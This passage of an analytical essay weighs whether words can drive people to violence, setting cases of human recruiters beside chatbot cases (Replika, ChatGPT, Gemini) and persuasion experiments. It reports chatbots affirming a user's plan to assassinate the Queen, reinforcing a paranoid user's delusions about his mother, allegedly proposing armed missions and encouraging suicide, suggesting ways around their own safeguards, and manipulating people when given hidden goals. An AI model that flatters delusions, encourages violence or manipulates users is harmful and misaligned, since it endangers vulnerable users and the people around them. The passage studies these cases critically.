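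The guides sometimes used more than words. Al-Sudani arranged for Jalloh to receive $700. One of the men accused of the March 2024 Moscow concert hall attack, which killed more than 130 people, said under interrogation that a preacher on Telegram had offered him money. Dass thinks a network of people on the ground probably also contributed to that attack.

### What selection does

Suppose a recruiter writes to 10,000 sympathisers, of whom ten are already close to violence. Left alone, two of those ten would attack somebody. With his encouragement, five would. The numbers are invented, but the sum shows how little power he needs:

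extra attacks = 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3

The recruiter has had no effect on the other 9,990 people he wrote to. An investigator who starts from the attacks will find five attackers, each with encouraging messages from him on their phone, and may well conclude that he can turn people into killers. Even if his messages had no effect, there would still be two attackers with such messages on their phones, and he could take credit for both attacks. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens note that contact of this kind lets Islamic State claim attacks it had little to do with. As with the chatbot in the earlier example of added risk, the number of extra attacks grows with the number of people he can reach.

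Real recruiters have less sorting to do because the most willing people come to them. Abdulkader, Lutchman and Munther Omar Saleh of New York all went looking for a guide. Saleh asked Hussain whether it was permissible for a friend to die in an attack the friend was already planning. Hussain said yes, and the exchange involved very little persuasion.

Melchert-Dinkel found people on suicide forums, where users were often already considering suicide. In a police interview summarised in the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2012), he estimated that he had made about ten suicide pacts and that perhaps five of those people had died, though he was sure only of Drybrough and Kajouji. Nobody knows how many would have died without him, since they had sought out these forums and agreed to a pact. The same death rate among people chosen at random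 would be much stronger evidence of his influence.

He also said that he had asked 15 to 20 people to let him watch by webcam, and none did. These requests are the closest his case comes to a test of whether he could get people to do something for him that they did not already want to do. Because he asked so few people, the true rate of agreement could still have been nearly one in five.

### How much was left for words to do

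Everyone in these cases had considered the act before the speaker pressed for it, apart from a few recruits who had at first planned to fight abroad. They all also knew what the act involved. Melchert-Dinkel lied about who he was and what he would do, but his victims knew the act would be fatal, unlike the women at Kuala Lumpur airport. Some of the recruits also wanted the act to be permitted. Saleh asked Hussain for a religious ruling, and the answer gave his friend's plan a legitimising context, much as the caller's supposed rank did for his instructions in Kentucky.

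The speakers differed most in their ties to the listener. Carter had been intimate with Roy for years and was probably the only person he talked to about his plans. Melchert-Dinkel had known Kajouji for three days and Drybrough for less than a month. Hussain's authority came largely from his location inside Islamic State's territory, which let him present himself as a real member. The three who died by suicide were all depressed or otherwise mentally ill. The court records contain much less about the recruits' state of mind, although one recruit, Justin Sullivan of North Carolina, had murdered an elderly neighbour about six months before his arrest for planning a mass shooting.

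Roy is the only one of them described as stopping partway through the act and resuming because someone told him to, so his death is the best evidence here that words can overcome a person's refusal. But he was a young man who had wanted to die, on and off, for two years, and his girlfriend had threatened him with treatment he didn't want. He was torn about his own death, which is very different from being willing to kill someone else.

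The best comparison for the guided attacks would be with the period after the guides were gone. Air strikes killed Hussain in August 2015 and al-Sudani in April 2016, and Dass finds that guided plots fell sharply after 2016. But with fewer guides, one would expect fewer guided plots whether or not the guides' words had made anyone more dangerous. The total number of plots would be more informative, but it is also hard to interpret because Islamic State was losing territory and appeal in the same years.

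People have continued to plot attacks in Islamic State's name. ISD's *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026) counts two attacks in the United States that year, the first successful ones in eight years, and five plots that the authorities stopped. According to United Nations figures quoted in *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State*, police in Europe broke up four cells made up of 25 minors who had met in the same online groups. If teenagers can give one another the encouragement that Hussain once supplied from Syria, removing any one speaker may prevent fewer attacks than his messages would suggest.

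## Chatbot users who killed or planned to kill

Carter, Melchert-Dinkel and Islamic State's guides all wanted something from the people they wrote to. A chatbot generates replies to whatever its user types, and nobody has shown that one ever aimed to cause a death. But it is available at any hour and can exchange messages with millions of people at once. Unlike Eyraud and Nielsen, it also leaves a written log.

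Companies and lawyers still hold most of the chat logs that ought to make these the best documented cases of all. Three cases have become public in some detail, but a court heard evidence and made findings only in the first. The main source for each of the other two is a complaint, in which the person suing sets out what they hope to prove.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

At about ten past eight on Christmas morning 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged nineteen, was walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow. He told the police officer who approached him that he was there to kill the Queen. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The judge still had to decide how ill Chail had been, and heard psychiatric evidence over six days. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*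 (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the judge's findings.

Chail said that a family visit to Amritsar in 2018 had made him angry about the 1919 massacre there, in which troops under British command fired on an Indian crowd. He told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he conceived the plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre and to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied to several of the armed forces and to the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family. Later he looked for a gun on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

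He did not join Replika, an app in which users create an artificial companion and talk to it, until 2 December. He called his Sarai. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that the two had exchanged more than 5,000 messages by Christmas, many of them intimate. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai.

Chail introduced the idea of killing. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him, and it replied "Absolutely I do." On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai replied that this was "very wise", and when he asked why, it said that he was very well trained. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

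In other replies, Sarai discouraged Chail from dying. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but then agreed that they would be united in death.

Two months after his arrest, Chail told the police that he had been hiding in what he thought was the perfect spot when he remembered "the woman" telling him his purpose was to live. He decided he was not a killer and walked out towards the armed officer. He had an obvious interest in presenting his surrender as a change of heart, but Hilliard accepted the account. By this account, a reply from Sarai led him to abandon a plan it had earlier called wise. Sarai's replies about the assassination seem to have been inconsistent, approving or discouraging it depending on what he had just typed.

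The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. He had heard voices since childhood, after sexual abuse, and came to believe that Sarai was an angel speaking to him through the app. Nigel Blackwood, for the prosecution, thought he was lonely and angry but not psychotic, while two doctors who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was psychotic. The judge accepted that Chail was psychotic on Christmas Day and found that the psychosis could have begun no earlier than September. But the judge also found that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because Chail had the idea months earlier, when he was well enough to work.

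Unlike the hypnosis trials, this case includes a period before the influence began, when Chail chose his victim, applied for jobs that would bring him closer to her and bought the weapon. Sarai's words were therefore not necessary for his intention or most of his preparation, but they may have helped him go through with the journey to Windsor. Dr Brown, one of the Broadmoor doctors, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to this encouragement, and even Blackwood thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Chail told Brown that joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive. If so, since he expected the guards to shoot him, the chatbot may have contributed more by making his own death attractive than by approving of the killing.

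It is harder to say what he would have done without the app. He wrote in his journal on the night before his arrest that not much could have stopped him. Later he speculated that he would not have committed the offences if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him a job. Both statements may be unreliable, because he may have rewritten parts of the journal to suit a story, and he was a patient awaiting sentence when he made the later one.

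He received a nine-year sentence, to begin in hospital, with a further five years on licence. The judge reduced the sentence because of his mental disorder but did not reduce it separately because of the chatbot. Replika had not answered the BBC's questions when the story appeared. Its terms and conditions described the app as designed to improve users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

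On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. The medical examiner ruled that he had killed her and then himself. He had lived with her since 2018, the year of his divorce, and police reports from late 2018 onwards describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

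Soelberg began posting videos about AI chatbots in October 2024 and later published many of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. He regarded it as his best friend and expected to meet it again after death, as Chail did with Sarai. Because he posted the conversations himself, they are better evidence than a lawyer's summary, although he chose which ones to show.

He feared that people were watching him and trying to kill him. When he suggested that the new packaging on a vodka bottle meant someone was trying to poison him, ChatGPT replied that the change fitted a covert attempt on his life. He told it that his mother had put drugs in his car's air vents, and it responded as if this were true. When he asked it to search a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it described symbols that it linked to his mother and a demon. It also assured him that his risk of delusion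 was "near zero" and suggested ways to test whether his mother was a spy.

In December 2025, First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). The bank alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). It also alleges that the conversations persuaded him that he had made the chatbot conscious and that he had a "divine instrument system" in his neck and brain (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. The estate complains that OpenAI has not handed over the full chats.

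In the exchanges described so far, ChatGPT doesn't tell Soelberg to kill his mother. The alleged influence works the way Watkins thought hypnosis might, by making an attack look like self-defence. But the hypnotist gave Watkins's soldier his false belief, whereas Soelberg seems to have brought at least the poisoning theory to the chatbot himself, and ChatGPT gave him reasons to keep believing it.

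He had lived with his mother for about seven years, ill for much of that time, and had not killed her before he became absorbed in these conversations, which is some evidence that they mattered. But a man who is becoming more paranoid will probably also talk more to a chatbot that agrees with him when other people don't, so his worsening illness could explain both the chats and the killing. The same problem arises with a man in Readfield, Maine, who killed his wife in February 2025. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to fourteen hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. Such heavy use could have made him ill or been a symptom of an existing illness.

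A full, dated log of Soelberg's chats would help distinguish between these explanations. It would show whether he or the chatbot first described his mother as an enemy, and whether he ever came close to doubting the idea before the chatbot persuaded him again.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. He had been using Google's chatbot Gemini, and in March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google for wrongful death and product liability. All claims below about the conversations are the father's allegations.

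Gavalas fell in love with Gemini and came to believe that it was a conscious superintelligence that he had to free from "digital captivity", according to Fortune (2026). It called itself his wife and addressed him as "my king". Between 29 September and 1 October, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Gemini sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) says he was to intercept a humanoid robot supposedly arriving there by truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy all records and witnesses. He drove ninety minutes to the site but gave up the mission when the truck never came. Gemini then began to encourage his suicide, telling him that his consciousness would survive his body.

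If this is accurate, it comes closer to verbal coercion than any other chatbot case, because the program proposed the violence. Chail had a target before he started using Replika, whereas the complaint, as quoted by the Miami Herald, alleges that Gemini "pushed Jonathan to stage a mass casualty attack". The story also resembles Hardrup's account of the guardian spirit X, who gave him a mission and exempted him from ordinary morality. However, Nielsen shared a prison cell with Hardrup for years, while the events in Joel Gavalas's complaint took place over roughly two months.

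The word "pushed" leaves open the main question of who started the story. In a long conversation that has turned into a story, each side adds to what the other has written. If Gavalas had asked Gemini to play a captive machine in a spy thriller, its instructions would have begun as lines in a game he was directing. They could have had the same effect on him once he stopped seeing it as a game, but Gemini would have supplied the plot for a story he had started, and the case would look more like Soelberg's. The beginning of the conversation matters most here, so selected quotations from the end cannot settle the question.

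No one knows what he would have done if a truck had arrived. Driving ninety minutes with weapons is much stronger evidence of willingness than agreeing in a chat. But he never reached the point of having to act against a living person, where Chail and some of Milgram's subjects stopped.

His state of mind before August 2025 matters as much as the log. The complaint attributes his delusions to Gemini. Medical records and the testimony of people who knew him could show whether he was already delusional when he began to confide in the chatbot.

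BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that Google disputes the claims. The father also alleges that Google's moderation system marked the account 38 times for sensitive content and that no employee looked at the conversations. The significance of that number depends on how many other accounts collect as many marks in two months because their users write crime novels or are merely sad.

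### Users who came with a plan

In a larger group of cases, the user reportedly asked a chatbot for help or wrote to it about violence. These cases have led to most of the lawsuits, but they are weaker evidence that a chatbot can persuade anyone to kill.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. PBS reports that Florida authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about the time and place that would produce the most victims, and about guns and ammunition. A person who asks such questions is already thinking seriously about an attack. The answers may have made the attack deadlier, which would be a serious harm, but they are little evidence of why he wanted to carry it out. But authorities say the chatbot also told him that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. That might have influenced whom he chose, much as Islamic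 State's guides turned willing men towards new targets, though he attacked a university and so does not seem to have acted on it. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided that the account did not show a credible or imminent plan.

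The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles that relied partly on unnamed sources. The articles reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made as "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and also suggested ways to get around its own safeguards. Praise from a companion goes beyond technical help because it may encourage someone who is wavering, but she had already made the device when ChatGPT praised it.

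In some cases the user had to persuade the chatbot to help. Tristan Roberts, an eighteen-year-old in Prestatyn, Wales, murdered his mother in October 2025 after asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about weapons. It refused at first and answered only when he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. It is hard to argue that a chatbot talked a user into a crime when he had to trick it into helping.

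James Gates, who is suing over his own alleged poisoning, blames ChatGPT for his wife's alleged delusions as well as for the murder plan, so his case partly resembles Soelberg's. According to Law360, one of the alleged delusions was that he meant to leave her with nothing if they divorced. The plan allegedly covered how to get away with the crime, and someone who asks for that already knows that what she intends is a crime. Finding out whether ChatGPT changed her mind about her husband would require reading what she wrote about him before it had responded.

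A third kind of suit involves no attempt to kill. In April 2026 a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her claim that he could not have produced such documents so fast without ChatGPT. That claim is plausible and easy to test, unlike the claim about his delusions, and the two need separate proof.

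Added risk can be divided in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that one angry man in a hundred would carry out an attack without a chatbot. If technical help allows more of the men who try to succeed, raising the figure to two in a hundred, the added risk is one in a hundred even though nobody changed his mind about killing. If the men could have found the same information with a search engine, the added risk might be close to zero. A safeguard that blocks answers to technical questions would reduce this risk but would not have helped in Soelberg's case, because he needed no technical help.

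### How a long conversation can strengthen a delusion

The chatbots that Soelberg and Gavalas used run on language models, which generate each reply from the conversation so far. If a user writes early on that his mother is a spy, that sentence remains part of the text the model uses for later replies. A reply that assumes she is a spy fits that text more smoothly than one that questions it. Companies also train their models partly on human judgments of which answers are better, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

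Valentina Pitardi of the University of Surrey, who has studied Replika, told the BBC that such companions always agree with users and so reinforce whatever the users are thinking. "Always" is too strong, since Sarai sometimes disagreed with Chail, but even frequent agreement can mislead someone who treats it as evidence.

For example, a man thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour is poisoning him and asks a chatbot on five different days. He assumes that it would agree nine times in ten if he were right and three times in ten if he were wrong. Each agreement then triples the odds, and after five of them he calculates:

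odds = (1/99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.45, a probability of about 71%

His arithmetic is right, but he overestimates how much the chatbot's agreement tells him. If it would agree nine times in ten whether or not anyone was poisoning him, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still put the probability at 1%. Five answers from the same program, based on the same story, are also not five independent opinions. People with fixed delusions usually start far closer to certainty than this man. The chatbot may harm them mostly by failing to raise the doubts that a friend or a doctor would have raised.

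The problem is made worse by memory, a feature OpenAI introduced in 2024 and turned on by default, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the feature reinforces whatever personal information people share and draws them further in. Before this, a worried user could get something like a second opinion by opening a new chat, which had no record of his theory, but with memory on, the new chat may draw on what he said about it before.

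A week after Chail joined Replika, Sarai asked him how he felt about role-play, perhaps a romantic one. On 18 December he asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. Neither reply is exactly a lie within role-play, but Chail was losing track of where the role-play ended. Hilliard thought that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way but refused to accept the results. A notice reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably not have helped him much, because Sarai had already told him so.

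Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. After the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT may respond properly at first, for instance by giving a crisis line, but become less reliable over a long exchange. This is probably because a warning learned from short test conversations has less influence on a reply when the model is also working from hundreds of pages of friendly talk. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed Raine to help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. Both statements may be true, but other replies could still have made things worse.

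The program need not have invented the delusion for any of this to happen. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata found familiar psychotic themes in Soelberg's chats, such as persecution and a special mission. People with psychosis have long built their delusions from whatever is around them. Rose Kamper, who shot Gilles de la Tourette, used hypnosis to explain her feeling that someone else controlled her. Chail heard voices in the static of his car radio as well as believing in Sarai, but only Sarai could actually tell him that his plan was wise.

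### What studies and logs can show

In 2025, Stanford researchers tested how chatbots respond to severe symptoms such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis. The chatbots often failed to respond appropriately and sometimes gave replies that could escalate a crisis. Because researchers can send the same message repeatedly to several chatbots, such tests can establish how each one replies when a user sounds psychotic. The tests do not measure how those replies affect someone who is psychotic, and many of the models tested have since been replaced.

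Real chat logs show what people wrote when nobody was testing them. Florida's Attorney General cites a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that found, among other things, a claim that school shootings are "a perfect tool for the deep state". This proves that the chatbot has produced such replies. But complaints usually include the worst examples, and a list of bad replies doesn't show how common they are or whether any reader believed them. Pitardi's finding that Replika tends to accentuate negative feelings has a related limit, because people who are already unhappy may be more likely to want an artificial companion.

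Reports from psychiatric wards can add a diagnosis and a history, which chat logs usually lack. But ward doctors do not see people who talked to a chatbot about similar fears and felt better, and they cannot tell which of their patients would have been admitted that month anyway. Even a thousand such reports could not show how much chatbot use adds to the risk without data on similar people who never used a chatbot.

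A more informative study would follow people with early symptoms and record their delusions and chatbot use every week. If heavy use regularly came before a worsening of symptoms, and symptoms did not also predict heavier use, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger. It still would not be conclusive, because a sleepless week can lead to both heavier use and worse symptoms. Killings are so rare that the study would probably have to measure conviction in a delusion instead of violence, so it would not show how often such conviction leads to violence.

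### The argument in court

Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026 the company faced more than fifty such lawsuits, thirty of them new suits about Tumbler Ridge. Several of the claims could succeed without proof that a chatbot persuaded anyone.

Much of the dispute concerns foreseeability, meaning whether a company could reasonably have expected the harm. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died at Florida State, says OpenAI knew that something like this would happen because it had happened before. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss a Florida State suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Both claims could be true, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain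 that some will plan murders without knowing which. The case may depend on whether the law requires the company to foresee the general danger or the particular attack.

OpenAI also says it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. American law does not usually oblige people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, although some users treat its product as one. The argument that the company did not know is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, because staff had looked at the account and OpenAI had banned it. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police. His apology did not admit a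 legal duty, and the families would still have to show that calling the police in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

Joel Gavalas makes a product defect claim, which avoids the question of what the company knew about one user. On this theory the design itself is at fault, for instance because it keeps a deluded user in a fantasy that a safer design would have broken off. The companies can answer that a chatbot's replies are speech, not a product like a car. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi told the federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment this way. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled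 several such suits in January 2026, so those cases will not produce a verdict on the point.

The rulings on Carter and Melchert-Dinkel are only a partial guide to the chatbot cases, because both defendants were people who meant what they wrote. But the Minnesota court's distinction between encouraging and assisting fits these cases rather well. The Florida State complaints are mostly about assistance with a plan, while the chatbot's replies to Soelberg encouraged a belief.

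Courts often treat a deliberate crime, such as a user's decision to kill, as an intervening act that breaks the link between an earlier careless act and the harm, unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. Joshi, in *Complaint*, sues the gunman as well as OpenAI's companies, so a jury could divide the blame. If the user was deluded, stressing how ill he was helps the families argue that he did not choose freely, but it also makes it easier to argue that he might have killed without the chatbot. Stressing that he was well until he started using the chatbot makes its part look larger, but the families then need good evidence that he was well.

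Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that they advertised ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while it aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide. To win on deception, the state has to show that the advertising misled consumers, but it does not have to show why any particular gunman fired. Private suits have also continued. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports one that a survivor filed in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

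On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages on weapons and explosives, which are to be held back while the parties work out how to seal them. OpenAI had asked her to keep all the logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute on stored messages. She found none of these reasons sufficient and noted that the government of British Columbia opposed the secrecy. She did not rule on who was to blame, but she described ChatGPT's replies to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases, The Canadian Press reports.

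Readers of those logs will be able to check who first wrote about killing and whether the replies became more approving over time. The suits may be decided on whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. If jurors find that it should have, they can hold the company liable for the deaths at Tumbler Ridge even if they believe that nothing ChatGPT wrote made Van Rootselaar more willing to kill.

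## Experiments on what AI can persuade people to believe and do

Chat logs like Van Rootselaar's cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Experimenters can estimate a persuasive chatbot's effect by choosing at random who talks to it. They have done this with more than 100,000 people, but only for mild outcomes such as opinions, petitions and small sums of money. AI companies have since released newer versions of all the models tested.

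### Opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to the strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3) ended up about 9 to 12 points closer to the model's position. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

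Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than giving them no strategy. The researchers also built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Using ten times more computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal details about the listener added about 0.4. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

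The tiny effect of personal details is surprising if one expects an AI manipulator to exploit its victim's weak points. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a larger effect. In this experiment, 900 people held ten-minute debates against another person or GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons where the two differed (1.81/2.81 ≈ 0.64). Without the details, GPT-4 did not clearly beat people, and having the details did not help human debaters.

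Because of a calculation error, the researchers' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew the paper's additional claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without. The corrected difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal details still beat human debaters, but the details may not be the reason. On the topics people felt most strongly about, its advantage over them was no longer statistically significant.

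Random members of the public are also not very good persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against more skilled people: the best persuaders from a tournament among 1,154 online workers, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

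| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 14 points |

The AI won by writing more. It produced almost 300 words per reply within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

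This is very different from the power people attributed to hypnotists. Such persuasion and manipulation can matter a great deal in an election, but these listeners were free to disagree, and most changed their views only partly.

The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is some evidence that people had not merely been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

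*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* instead reports effects that grew with time. In this 2026 study, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the shift was larger two weeks later. An effect that grows after one short chat is unusual, and such a small study needs repeating. The punishments people favoured did not change, although their moral judgements had shifted.

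### Petitions, purchases and small sums

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. After about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. It had much less effect on a tedious task in which people could raise money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, adding 2.3 clicks on average.

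Across 15 versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on petition signatures (correlation 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for winning signatures. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and won signatures mainly from people who did.

People in that second group already agreed with the cause but had not yet acted, so there was no refusal to overcome. Most of Islamic State's recruits were in roughly the same position when its guides found them. The result is a reason to worry about what a chatbot could do with willing people, but it is not evidence of verbal coercion.

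Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern with money in the last of their 2026 experiments on expert persuaders. They let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

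People may be harder to persuade when more money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how they split the money. With about 150 people recruited for each group, the study could have missed a small effect, and a chatbot instructed to raise funds may push harder than an adviser.

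Chatbots are more persuasive when people have little reason to care which option they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot had instructions to sell it, versus 22% in a comparison group. Picking at random would have given 20%.

None of these experiments separated manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a riskier investment fund or a particular food supplement. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. In another they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read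 one-sided information cards instead of talking to the AI.

In the conversations about public policy, 30% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 9% when it wasn't. The extra manipulation usually made no measurable difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success, though Gemini may have used them mostly when people were already resisting.

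Talking to Gemini changed behaviour more than reading the cards did on only two of six measures. More people were willing to sign a petition, and more invested a small bonus. The conversations did not clearly lead more people to donate, consult an adviser or pay for a supplement. The cards were also slanted, so these results show what a conversation adds to one-sided information. The combined effect of both may be larger.

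### Cheating and quarrels

People who cheat for money usually know it is wrong, so cheating is a better test of whether words can overcome scruples. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers paid more, up to £3 for a six, although only one participant in ten received the money. Before reporting, some participants read short advice written by another person or by GPT-J, a small language model that is long out of date.

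Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already cheating. Advice to cheat raised the average to 4.59 when GPT-J had written it and 4.58 when a person had. Advice to be honest had no effect, and neither did telling people whether the author was an AI.

Even a primitive model could therefore make people less honest, as effectively as a person could. But the dishonesty was slight, nobody could catch the cheats, and the only harm was a loss to a research budget. People who had read the advice to cheat also thought cheating was more common and easier to justify. The advice seems to have worked as permission, as Orne thought hypnosis might.

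People also cheat without encouragement when a machine does the lying for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants could instruct an AI to report for them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, over 84% were dishonest when they only had to set the AI a goal and never had to tell it to lie. Milgram's subjects were similarly compliant when someone else pressed the switch. People's scruples may weaken more when an AI carries out an act for them than when it argues for the act.

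In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied flattery, which matters more for cases like Soelberg's. They first tested 11 leading models on posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

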